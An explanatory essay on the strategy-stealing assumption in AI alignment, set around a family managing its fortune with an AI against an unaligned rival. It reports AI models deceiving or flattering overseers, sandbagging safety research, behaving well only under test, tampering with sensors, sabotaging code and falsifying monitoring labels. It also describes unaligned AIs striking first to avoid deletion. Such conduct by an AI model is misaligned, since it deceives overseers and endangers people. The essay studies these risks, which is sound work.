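Dai's main objection is that people make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands what they want and plans for it directly. For example, Dai thought people may not realise the value of strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take a long time to develop. Suppose the paperclip AI buys a dull stretch of coast in year four, and by year twenty that land is the only good site for a new kind of port. If the Marins' AI gathered only what the Marins thought valuable, it would not have bought that land.

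Christiano replied that if the Marins expect other people's resources to be more useful than their own, they would want their AI to do what the others are doing. Dai answered with a chess analogy. If you are playing against a superhuman AI, you may know that it is getting into better positions than you are and still not know where to move. Your only option is to let your own AI make all your decisions and play to win, ignoring any preferences you have about how to win.

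Christiano's idea of an instruction leaves room for this. He meant something more like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", or even an instruction to acquire flexible influence, than "Start a car company". An AI with such an instruction could buy the coast even if the Marins had never thought of it, just as a chess program can choose every move for a player who has asked it to win.

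This seems to answer part of the objection. The Marins don't need to know which resources are valuable as long as they can recognise the result. But chess has a fixed rule for winning, and the Marins also care about staying in control and avoiding serious harm. Someone has to judge whether a plan would achieve both, even when no human could have thought of the plan.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, restated this problem in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), drawing on an earlier discussion by Demski. If an AI acts to get a good rating from a person later, it has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person. One remedy is for the AI to judge each plan by what the person, as they are now, would think of it. A plan to brainwash the Marins would then score badly, because they would hate the idea now. But the Marins' limited knowledge then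 also limits the AI's own thinking. If a plan depends on physics they have never heard of, they would have no opinion for the AI to judge it by.

Christiano proposes giving the judge a great deal of help. In another essay on Arbital, *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an AI called Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Arthur chooses actions based on how Hugh would rate them if Hugh had powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time to think. Dai found it useful to distinguish understanding a plan from evaluating it. An AI that used only plans a human could understand couldn't match a superhuman strategy, but people might be able to evaluate a plan they don't understand if other AI systems checked parts of it. For instance, the Marins might get reliable answers about who could shut down a new port and what it would do to the river without ever understanding the engineering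 behind it.

Byrnes doesn't believe the training methods Christiano proposed in the 2010s would work very well. He still thinks the idea of judging plans by present approval may have some merit, and compares it to a person who is honest because someone they admire would be appalled by a lie. But he doesn't claim to know how to solve the problem of the judge's limited knowledge.

Some also doubt that an AI of this kind would differ from one that pursues a goal, and Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several statements of this worry. If the AI picks whichever action gets the highest approval score, it is maximising a score like any other goal-directed system, and the usual problems may return. For example, it might find a plan that scores well only because the judge overlooked something. One answer is that an approval-directed AI wouldn't maximise in this way, because people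 would disapprove of that. But nobody has spelled out what calculation it would do instead.

Obedience could also make it harder for an AI to make deals. A reader of *Corrigibility* pointed out that if users can always overrule their AI, other AI systems can't trust its promises more than they trust its users. If the Marins' AI agrees to share a port for fifty years, the daughter can cancel the agreement next week. The paperclip AI has no users who could do this. One reply was to treat binding agreements as a separate problem. If the Marins could bind themselves, such as through a court that enforces contracts, they could sign the agreement and let their AI carry it out. The AI would still obey them, but the agreement would limit their freedom.

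The exchange between Dai and Christiano ended without agreement. Dai wanted a detailed description of what a person and an AI would do when they "steal" a strategy, and of how this could be both corrigible and competitive over the long run. Without one, he thought it was unjustified to assume by default that strategy-stealing would succeed. Christiano said he mostly intended to give up on communication for now because it seemed too hard. He doubted that the ambiguity hid an important problem and thought the big problems in his proposal were elsewhere.

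### Acting on questions the family hasn't settled

The best way to invest often depends on what will happen, and the Marins may have no settled opinion about that. Taylor considers this problem in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf doesn’t always require good priors*, which she wrote before her theorems on coalitions. A prior is the probability you give to something before you see the evidence, so people with different priors can look at the same evidence and still disagree.

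In Taylor's deliberately odd example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and nobody knows which. Some solar panels absorb only green light and others only blue. If the Marins believe the sun will turn green, their AI should buy the panels that absorb green light. But suppose they haven't made up their minds, or the AI can't find out what they believe.

Taylor suggests that the AI should then divide its spending in the same proportions as everyone else. Suppose everyone else buys 594 green panels and 396 blue ones, which is 60% green. If the Marins can afford ten panels, their AI should buy six green and four blue. The family will then have 1% of the working panels whichever colour the sun turns. If the AI bought ten blue panels instead, the family would have about 2.5% of the working panels under a blue sun and none under a green one.

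As in Taylor's theorem, the AI can protect the family's share without knowing the unknown fact. She thinks the same method would work for some other questions, such as how much to care about the near future relative to the distant future, or which parts of the universe are best to colonise. If people want to keep up with a particular unaligned AI, their own AI can estimate which kinds of power that system will seek, then acquire the same kinds for them.

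As Taylor says, this is worse than acting on good beliefs of one's own. It also protects only the Marins' share of the electricity, not the total.

Copying beliefs can also be dangerous. Dai described a trick in which an AI looks for a claim that its opponent can't consult its human about and that, if true, would make the opponent likely to lose a war. It then adopts the belief that the claim is probably true, waits for the opponent to do the same, and offers a deal that greatly favours itself. In a lawsuit, the paperclip AI might similarly start acting as if a court were almost certain to cancel land titles like the Marins'. If their AI copied this belief, it might give up half the farm to avoid a trial.

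Christiano wasn't sure he had understood the trick, but referred back to his point that an aligned AI wouldn't copy its rival. This doesn't quite answer the worry if the AI uses Taylor's method, which depends on estimating what others believe. The AI would probably be safer using the choices of the whole market, because a single rival would have to spend a lot of money on a false belief to shift them.

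### When there is nothing definite to obey

Sometimes the Marins may have no intention for the AI to discover. Suppose that in year twenty-two it becomes possible to run a copy of a person's mind on a computer. The grandmother has a copy made before she dies, and the copy asks to cast her vote in the family's decisions. Another firm then offers to buy the farm, but the offer expires on Friday, and the family is so evenly split that the copy's vote would decide whether to accept.

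The Marins never considered whether a copy would be a member of the family, so the AI can't settle the matter from their past instructions. If it asks them, they have to answer a hard philosophical question by Friday, and it was meant to spare them that kind of hurry. If it guesses, it decides who its users are. If it lets the offer expire, it in effect sides with the people who didn't want to sell.

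One reader of Christiano's essay on decoupling objected that when a situation becomes strange enough, the user's intentions may not be well defined, and clarifying them takes the very deliberation that people were trying to keep separate from competition. The reader also expected competition to make such situations more common, because opponents gain an advantage by doing things the user has no concepts for, and new technology keeps raising questions about what the user wants. The reader expected the people in charge to become overwhelmed quite quickly unless competition was strongly limited.

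In many strange cases, the AI can still choose something reversible. It might lease the farm to the firm for five years instead of selling it. But this works only if a reversible option exists and competitors allow enough time to use it.

Christiano's best guess in the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* was that people would reach agreements quickly, before the slower deliberation, so that those who wanted to think for years or decades wouldn't fall far behind. He gave this a fairly low probability. He also thought that people might understand too little about colonising space to agree directly on how to divide it, and might have to agree on a process for deciding later. The Marins and their competitors could agree on a similar process for copied minds, for instance that no sale may depend on a copy's vote until a court has considered the question. But the Marins' AI would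 have to negotiate that agreement, so it would need to know what kind of process they would accept.

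## Can AI be made equally good at pursuing every goal?

The example so far has assumed that the Marins' AI manages a fortune about as well as the paperclip AI does. Somebody would have to build an AI that can do this, and Christiano ranks the failure to do so first among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption can be false.

This failure would deprive people of nearly every strategy, rather than just one kind as most of the other failures would, because almost every strategy will eventually require capable AI. In his interview with Filan, Christiano imagined a world where machines do virtually all the important thinking, and compared it to having ten bad employees for every human. He guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and that complete failure would mean losing close to everything.

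Alignment can also fail partially. Suppose developers can train AI to raise a farm's profits but not to keep a river healthy, because the accounts show profits every month and the state of a river is hard to judge. The Marin parents, who want a thriving farm, get excellent help. Their son, who wants a nature reserve, gets a well-meaning but mediocre assistant. He can't copy his parents' strategy of handing the work to an AI that is good at what they want.

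He could have the AI earn money, as his parents do, and spend it on the river later. But the money will help him only if he can eventually get AI that is good at looking after rivers, and if the profitable AI hasn't poisoned the river in the meantime.

### Value-neutral AI

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, treats the strategy-stealing assumption as a property that a single AI or training method can have. He named this property value-neutrality in 2019. If the same value-neutral AI works toward each of several goals, the initial division of resources among those goals stays the same.

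He measured departures from neutrality with a standard deviation, which says how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average:

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev{ V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y ∈ Y }

Here Y is the set of goals and f is the AI's way of turning a goal into behaviour. V_y(f(y)) is how well things are expected to go for goal y if the AI works on it, and V_y(no-op) is the same measure if the AI does nothing. If the AI improves the farm's profits by 8 units and the river's health by 2, the result is 3. If it improves both by 5, the result is 0, and the AI is perfectly neutral. This requires comparable units, which Hubinger assumes.

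Christiano's version of the assumption is about a world of competing groups. Hubinger's also applies when there is no unaligned rival, which he thinks is likely. He expects the first very advanced systems to be much alike, because copying a working design is easier than inventing another. Rohin Shah's question about where a small unaligned minority would come from then matters less, since even a single AI that tries to obey everyone could shift the future towards some values over others.

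Hubinger's example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Suppose he has an AI that tries to do whatever he says but is much better at making money than at improving the world. He might give it a lot of power so that it can make money, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might see the danger and do it anyway, because Google's competitors are using similar systems.

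Shah asked why people couldn't tell such an AI to hold back on the aims it understands until it has worked out the others. This seems reasonable for someone without rivals, but it is harder for Pichai, because a company that holds back may lose its market to one that doesn't.

### Measuring it in bits

A reader pointed out a flaw in the 2019 measure. Suppose the goals include making paperclips and making perpetual motion machines. No AI can make a perpetual motion machine, so even an even-handed AI gains a lot for one goal and nothing for the other, and the measure counts it as biased.

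In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), Hubinger tried to make easy and hard goals comparable. He judges an AI by how well it does compared with everything it could have done, instead of by how much it achieves. He borrows an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measures the quality of a choice by how unlikely a random choice would be to do as well. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely plans, ranked by how well they serve some goal. Halving the list ten times leaves only the best plan, so choosing it takes ten bits of "optimisation power". Choosing a plan that only just makes the best quarter takes two bits.

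To score a whole AI, Hubinger compares it with an imaginary machine called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of the plans. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 does roughly as well as someone who draws four plans at random and keeps the best. Let q* be the largest fraction for which the quantilizer still does at least as well as the AI. (Hubinger writes "smallest", but a more selective quantilizer never does worse, so the definition works only with the largest.) The AI's optimisation power for a goal U is then

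opt_U(M) = −log₂ q*

where M is the AI. A training method, written train, takes a goal and produces an AI that pursues it. The method is compatible with strategy-stealing over a set of goals Y if

stdev{ opt_U(train(U)) : U ∈ Y }

is small. Here is how three possible training methods would compare on the Marins' two goals:

| Training method | AI for profit | AI for the river | Standard deviation |
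|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Best 1/1,024 (10 bits) | Best 1/4 (2 bits) | 4 |
| Balanced | Best 1/64 (6 bits) | Best 1/64 (6 bits) | 0 |
| Poor | Best 1/2 (1 bit) | Best 1/2 (1 bit) | 0 |

The balanced and poor methods both get a perfect score, because the definition doesn't require an AI to be as good as whatever rivals use, which the Marins also need. Someone who cares only about profit will choose the specialised method and get a ten-bit AI, while the Marins, who wanted neutrality, have a six-bit one. To match every rival, a training method would have to do as well on each goal as the best method for that goal alone.

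Ranking plans works for hard goals but not for impossible ones. If the goal is to build a perpetual motion machine, all plans are equally useless, so a random pick from the whole list does as well as the AI, and the AI scores zero. Hubinger excludes such goals by requiring that a more selective quantilizer always does better.

Real plans aren't equally likely, so the definition also needs a weight for each one. Hubinger suggests giving more weight to simple plans, roughly halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, objected that complex goals take longer to specify. Suppose the same planning program takes 1,000 bits to write down, the goal "maximise profit" takes 50 and "keep the river healthy" takes 400. If no shorter programs do as well, the two systems score about 1,050 and 1,400 bits, although they plan equally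 well. Kosoy proposed correcting for the length of the goal, and Hubinger agreed. In this example, that means subtracting the goal's length, which leaves 1,000 bits for each system.

Another reader wasn't sure the difference should go away. An AI with one goal written into its code can't serve anyone else until somebody rewrites it, even if the rewrite would be easy. A further suggestion was to measure both how easily people can give a system a new goal and how well it then performs.

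Nobody could run this test as it stands on a real AI, because it requires a list of every value people might want the AI to serve and a way to rank, for each value, everything the AI could have done. Hubinger had earlier hoped to look inside a model and separate its goal from the procedure it uses to search for plans. If people could show that the search procedure was neutral, they would need to inspect only the goal, and could let the AI use strategies that are hard to justify individually. Shah doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the goal from the search procedure. A deceptive model might also behave neutrally only during testing. Hubinger replied that he wanted to examine the model's internal workings rather than its answers, but he accepted that a model that cares about what happens after the test could still cheat.

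### What people can't check

AI could be better at pursuing some goals than others because developers train it by rewarding good results, which they must be able to recognise. Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it themselves at least once during training, or if a model that gives good answers to questions they can check also provides it automatically. All other information is inaccessible. For example, you can check what Alice will say next by waiting and listening, but her thoughts may be inaccessible even if the model tracks them to predict her words. Similarly, you can check what your bank statement says, but it is much harder to check how much money you really have.

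The boundary isn't sharp. A model trained to predict tomorrow might also be able to predict next year, but Christiano doesn't know whether that would work.

This affects strategy-stealing because people need to recognise a good plan to benefit from it. Suppose an unaligned AI has a plan A that leads to lots of paperclips, and a matching plan A* leads to human flourishing. If people can verify that A makes paperclips but can't verify that A* is good for them, the existence of A* doesn't help them much.

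Christiano thinks three things together would make this dangerous:

- People care about facts they can't check.
- An AI that uses such facts has an advantage over one that doesn't.
- Some AI can use them to pursue a long-term goal that conflicts with what people want.

People care about facts they can't check. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy.

Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. Its code becomes impossible to maintain, its customers lose patience and it gets into trouble with regulators, because its measurements don't capture these problems. A rival that understands the whole business would beat it. So a system limited to checkable facts isn't generally a good competitor, even if its goal is easy to check.

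An unaligned AI doesn't have this limitation. Its training may have given it a simple long-term goal by accident. For example, a model rewarded for its total score over fifty minutes might come to pursue its score over fifty years. It could then use all its knowledge of customers, code and regulators to pursue that goal, even if no one could check its reasoning. Christiano points out that people need one particular goal, flourishing, to be accessible, while the danger arises if any long-term goal that benefits from power is accessible.

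The Marins would still face this difficulty if they asked only for flexible influence. It's much easier to say whether the family will be in a strong position next year than whether it will flourish in a century, but both depend on things they can't see. Their balance could be correct even if the AI had leaked their plans or offended their best customer. In the Filan interview, Christiano illustrates a gradual failure with a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. The person still has the money on paper but can't work out whom to hold responsible.

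### Asking the AI what it knows

One remedy is to get the AI to tell people what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people regardless of what was really happening. The model would know about the tampering, because it needs that fact to predict the picture. This knowledge is "latent" because the model uses it without reporting it.

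If people could ask "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" and rely on the answer, they could reject the plan. More generally, their AI could use everything it knew to search for plans, and people could still choose among them based on what would really happen. The unaligned AI would lose the advantage it gets from facts that people can't see.

The obvious way to get honest answers from a model is to train it on questions whose answers people already know and hope that it stays honest on the rest. But a model could do well in this training either by reporting what it believes or by giving whichever answer it predicts its trainers would find most convincing. These two policies produce the same answers when the trainers know the truth, but the second scores higher when the truth looks wrong to them.

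The flattering policy may also be easier to learn. A model that already understands people only has to replace each question with "What would they like to hear?", whereas an honest model must also learn to put its internal picture of the world into words. Christiano has suggested several ways to favour honesty, though he doesn't regard any of them as a solution. An older model might help check a newer one, or researchers might learn enough about a model's internal workings to tell the two policies apart. Honesty might also take less computation, since a flattering model must often work out the truth before deciding what to say.

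The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the three wrote their report, has since concentrated on explaining what happens inside neural networks. Researchers can estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. ARC is trying to work out this frequency from the network's structure instead, with a similar amount of computing. This might matter for safety because counting can easily miss something a network does only in rare circumstances.

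According to one ARC researcher, the centre made faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than at any time since 2022. The centre reports fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products. These methods are still far from letting anyone question a large model about a camera. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director describes the plan to use such explanations to detect and correct misalignment as an ambitious bet.

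*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a difficulty with that bet. An explanation of a network has limited room, so it has to leave most things out. It would need to include any scheming (an AI behaving well while secretly pursuing something else), even scheming that doesn't affect the network's performance, without using up its room on everything else that doesn't affect performance. The critic saw no way to do this. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, but the researcher didn't know whether the critic would find them more comforting.

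By 2026 the proposal had become a more definite research programme but had not produced a reliable method. That year Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

### Does practice on checkable tasks help with the rest?

Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it does well. This works especially well for code and mathematics, because a program can check the model's work by running the code or comparing the answer with a known one. Nobody can write a program that does this for advice about whether the Marins should sell their farm. The family may not know for ten years whether the advice was good, and even then they won't see what would have happened otherwise.

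Hubinger thought in 2020 that the training methods of the time made AI much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than other goals. This gap wouldn't matter much if skill at checkable tasks carried over completely to other tasks. Some carry-over seems likely, since a model that had learned to find errors in proofs might also find errors in a business plan. It is hard to tell how much of the gap remains, because comparing a model's progress in mathematics with its progress in ethical advice requires someone to mark the advice, and a marker who is easily impressed will overestimate the progress.

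An AI may also be able to do something well without trying to. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants to score well. Such an AI might do sloppy safety research that looks good, even if it were capable of better. The essay describes this as somewhat similar to the current situation. It proposes giving the AI its high score, which is easy to do, so that it can concentrate on the work, but admits that more ambitious unwanted goals might then take over. This is opinion, not experimental evidence, but it suggests how training on checkable tasks could make a model more capable without making its advice equally trustworthy.

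Alignment research has the same imbalance. When the Anthropic researchers tested whether AI could automate some of it, they chose known failures such as deception, partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They also cited an argument that automated research is more dangerous on tasks where people may not notice its mistakes. Starting there is sensible, but AI may then speed up the measurable parts of alignment long before it helps with the parts that strategy-stealing most depends on.

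The leading models of 2026 don't reliably meet even the simpler condition of trying to do what people want. In July of that year Anthropic published four case studies in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers. We can't tell from case studies how common such behaviour is, but a family that entrusted its fortune to an AI for thirty years would need it to be extremely rare. The false labels are particularly worrying because people may depend on AI monitors to detect problems.

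### Institutions have the same problem

People had trouble with measurable goals long before AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of schools that care about education but measure test scores, and countries that care about welfare but measure GDP. Each measure is related to the real aim but leaves part of it out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where such simplified measures replace the richer values people started with.

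Christiano lists institutions separately from AI among the possible failures, because it may be easier to build an organisation that pursues a checkable goal. Suppose one school tries to make children curious while another drills them for tests, and the government pays schools by their test results. The second school grows. The first can copy its methods only by drilling its own children, which defeats its purpose, so it has no equivalent strategy for producing curious children.

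Measurement doesn't always ruin institutions. Neth examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and a school can use tests sensibly if people also pay attention to what the tests miss. A teacher can notice that a child has stopped asking questions, and parents can complain or move their children to another school. These corrections depend on people who know things the figures don't include.

If schools gave AI the teachers' work but could train it only on test results, scores might keep rising with no teacher left to notice that the children were bored. An AI that honestly reported everything it knew could instead tell parents about things that no test had measured.

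## What happens when a minority can destroy what others value?

Suppose people get AI that serves them as well as a rival's AI serves the rival's goal. The rival may still end up with far more than its share if it can destroy what everyone is competing for.

In Christiano's example, agents with values X make up 99% of the world and agents with values Y make up 1%. The Y-agents may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly, and he says the X-agents have no way to copy this threat.

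Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the whole world is worth 100 to either side, half of it is worth 50, and a ruined world is worth nothing. Without threats, the X-agents get 99 and the Y-agents get 1. If the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half, and mean it, they risk 1 for a chance at 50, so the threat is worth making if the X-agents give in more than 2% of the time. If the X-agents make the same threat to get the last 1%, they risk 99 for a chance at 100, so they need the Y-agents to give in more than 99% of the time. Their threat would be foolish, and the Y-agents would have little reason to believe it.

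Splitting the majority into 99 groups, as in Taylor's proof, doesn't help either. Each group could demand half the world, as the Y-agents do, but a hundred groups can't have half each. If they all carry out their threats, each gets nothing. These shares are equal, as the symmetry of the game requires, but Taylor's theorem gives the majority 99% only because it assumes the shares always add up to one.

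If the X-agents refuse, they keep 99 if the Y-agents are bluffing and get nothing if they aren't. Giving in gets them 50, so refusing is better only if a bluff is at least slightly more likely than not. But giving in may encourage the next small group to try the same thing.

Christiano has no strong view about how serious this problem is, though he could imagine it being a big deal. He notes that it could also come up in the short term.

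### Threats smaller than the end of the world

People often care about what others do with their own property, so a threat doesn't have to involve the whole world. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. With ordinary trade, by contrast, both sides can agree that it has made nothing worse.

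Forethought thinks people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others. If so, they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

Threats that people do carry out could be worse. Many moral views count bad things more heavily than good things, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for them. Suppose 99% of resources go to good ends and 1% to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on harm outweighs a hundred units spent on good, the future as a whole is slightly worse than nothing. Forethought says that it hasn't looked into the subject deeply and that very little public writing exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

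### Reckless and destructive rivals

Some agents gain an advantage without threatening anyone, because they care little whether the world survives. Christiano calls this recklessness. Suppose a new technology lets its users grow much faster but has a 5% chance each year of killing everyone, or about 40% over ten years. If the cautious majority refuses to use it, the reckless minority pulls ahead in every future in which anyone survives. If the majority copies the minority, it keeps its share but makes extinction more likely.

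Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a major problem overall, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he doesn't think the difference in numbers is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He says this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong even today.

This is not very comforting, because it makes accidents seem less important only by making deliberate destruction seem more important. Dai pointed out that Christiano's list didn't separately include people who want to kill everyone. Some people do want this, for example to end all suffering, and they could build AI with the same goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and said this might be worth treating separately from recklessness. They only have to succeed once, and they may be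 hard to buy off because they don't want a share of a living world.

Small groups can leave the cost of guarding against such people to the large one. If this lets a group with 1% of the world's wealth grow by 6% a year while the rest of the world grows by 5%, the group would still have only about 2.5% after a century. The majority could prevent even that by making everyone pay. Christiano similarly suggests that the majority could tax savers if some groups gain influence by saving more than others. But the majority can tax only the groups it can find.

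### Dai's button game

Dai has also described a small game in which a willingness to take risks pays off even though nobody takes one. Two players, A and B, compete, and at most one of them can win. They value the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

So A would like to win but would also be fairly happy if B won, while B cares only about winning.

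Player A moves first and can press a button, surrender, or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. Surrendering gives player B the win. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The way to solve the game is to start with the last decision:

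1. If A has passed, B can press and expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, or pass and expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Surrendering would get B nothing, so B presses.
2. A can predict this. If A passes, B will press and win 60% of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
3. If A presses, A can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. If A surrenders, B certainly wins, which is worth 2 to A. So A surrenders.

B wins and nobody presses the button. Without the button, each player would have won half the time, and A's expected payoff would have been 2.5.

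A also does badly when it moves second. If B passed, A would pass too, because an even chance is worth 2.5 to A and pressing is worth only 1.8. B would then expect 1.5, so it presses immediately to get 1.8, and A expects 1.2.

A is at a disadvantage because A has more to lose. If A cared only about winning, as B does, A would press at once and win 60% of the time. The rules allow A to do this, but A would be giving up a certain 2 for an expected 1.8.

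Dai's explanation is that the game breaks the unit-sum condition. If winning counts as getting the whole prize, the shares add up to one when somebody wins but to zero when both players lose. Rescaling the players' values wouldn't fix this, because B doesn't care whether A wins or both lose, but A cares a great deal, so A can lose without B gaining.

A surrenders because B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A. If it were worth only 1, A would press the button. People facing a paperclip AI in this game would also press it and accept a 40% chance that everyone loses, because the AI's victory would be worth almost nothing to them. The game is therefore a better model of two human groups with overlapping values. In Christiano's example, people facing the AI have more reason to give in because they would keep half the world.

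One reply to Dai was that if people had completely solved alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about long-run resources, with a few exceptions. Dai answered that the possibility of war breaks this condition even if no war ever happens, because only one side can use it as a threat. He also denied that easy negotiation would solve the problem. In the button game, the players reach an efficient outcome without fighting, but the more cautious player still does worse. This weakens the case for treating the future as a prize of fixed size, which relied on groups eventually reaching efficient outcomes, because they may do so and still divide the future according to who was more willing to ruin it.

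### Wasting the prize

Competitors can also destroy value without threatening each other. In another of Dai's examples, two players each own half of a galaxy and race to settle a second one. Each spends part of what it owns on the race, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to their spending. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

galaxies. A should keep spending until the last bit of spending gains no more than it costs, and B should do the same. This happens when each spends 0.25, or half of what it started with. They then split the second galaxy equally, so each has 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have had a whole one.

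In this race, copying your rival keeps both sides' shares equal, but a quarter of the total is lost. The race is an easier problem than extortion because both sides would gain from agreeing to stop.

It isn't clear that a real race through space would be so wasteful. One objection was that spacecraft can travel at close to the speed of light with only a tiny fraction of the available resources, so using more would gain very little. Dai replied that players could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

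### Striking first

The first-strike objection is that an AI with 1% of the world's resources might, instead of bargaining, try to take everything by killing nearly everyone in a single attack that nobody can block. People could destroy the AI first with overwhelming force, but only if they had found it.

The strategy-stealing assumption requires only that people have some strategy as good as the AI's attack, so they wouldn't have to copy the attack itself. But someone still has to identify an equally good strategy.

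Taylor's theorem is little help here, even where it applies. Imagine a hundred equal groups, one of them an unaligned AI, each able to prepare a strike that kills all the others and leaves their resources intact. Whoever strikes first gets everything, so the shares still add up to one. If the 99 human groups all prepare as eagerly as the AI, there is a 99% chance that one of them strikes first. Humans then have the 99% expected share that the theorem guarantees. But even if a human group wins, it has killed the other 98 human groups.

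Countries usually try to prevent a first strike by threatening to retaliate, which works on a rival with something to lose. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI may have nothing to lose. If it wants to survive but expects its developers to delete it, even a small chance of taking over is better than certain defeat. It might also attack because it overestimates its chances. One hopeful consequence, according to the essay, is that the first such attacks may come from systems no stronger than humanity, so people might survive them and take the warning seriously.

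Steven Byrnes argued in 2022 that even people with aligned AI may be unable to defend the world if attacking is easier than defending. An unaligned AI could start wars, spread diseases or ruin harvests, and people couldn't do most of these things back to it. Laws, customs and disagreements about what to do would also hold people back. A commenter on the same essay about a multipolar world considered nuclear weapons the biggest danger and recommended Byrnes's post for its discussion of them. An AI wouldn't have to build nuclear weapons to use them against people, because people have already built thousands.

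Alignment alone doesn't remove this danger. Suppose several countries have perfectly aligned AI, and each orders its AI to protect its citizens and destroy its enemies. If destruction is easier than protection, each AI may destroy its country's enemies but fail to protect its citizens.

### Is attack easier than defence?

The offence–defence balance compares how much an attacker and a defender must each invest to win. The term comes from military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks on organisations that are slow to improve their security. The balance favours defence if a defender can stop a million-dollar attack for much less than a million dollars.

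One reason for optimism is that military advantages often don't last. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that countries have struggled to keep new technologies secret from each other. An attacker with a new weapon may conquer one victim, but the others will notice and acquire the weapon too, which is close to strategy-stealing. The essay also gives the pessimists' answer that human bodies have weaknesses an AI doesn't share. A secret weapon that works against everyone at once would also leave nobody to learn from the first victim's mistakes.

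The best evidence about AI comes from computer security. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls it unclear how the balance between attack and defense will change. An attacker may need to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all to be safe. But an attack usually takes several steps, and a defender can detect it at any of them. If a defender has a 30% chance of noticing each step, a five-step attack goes unnoticed only about 17% of the time.

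AI can help defenders fix their software and help attackers break into it. In a competition run by the American military research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. According to the update, defenders in some cases now have only days to deal with a flaw after it becomes public, and this time is likely to shrink further.

A more direct test is to let AI systems fight each other. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used contests in which AI agents try to break into their opponent's computers while protecting their own. You can't defend a hospital's computers by switching them off, so the study also used stricter measures of defence that required the computers to stay available. On these measures, it found no statistically significant difference between how often attackers got in and how often defenders succeeded, a result it describes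 as near-parity. A small test can miss a real difference, so this doesn't prove that the two sides are equal, but it counts against the view that attackers must always have the advantage.

In these contests somebody had set up an AI defender, but many real organisations haven't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. The Marins' shipping firm could have well-defended computers and still be unable to operate because the harbour's system was ten years out of date.

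The situation looks worse in biology, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attack currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that AI built for defence can speed up attack, and says that how to steer the balance towards safety is an open question.

These results don't give a single answer for every field, and an attacker can choose the field. An AI that can't win with computer viruses can try a biological attack instead. The defenders' performance in their weakest field therefore matters most, and good results in computer security are little evidence of it.

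### What can the majority do?

A majority can often prevent a threat instead of responding to it. In Christiano's example, the 99% could use their resources to find and confiscate the Y-agents' weapons before anyone makes a demand. They could also restrict dangerous technologies for everyone, including themselves, so they wouldn't have to identify the dangerous groups in advance.

How much policing this takes depends on how many resources an attacker needs. If only large armies can do serious damage, it may be enough to watch for large armies. An extreme case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, every settled place would need guards. Nobody knows whether this is possible. It is also uncertain whether defence would be easier than attack in a space war, though one participant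 in these discussions guessed that there is roughly an 80% chance it would be.

Such policing would also be dangerous. People with the power to inspect every laboratory and stop any project might use it to stop projects they merely dislike.

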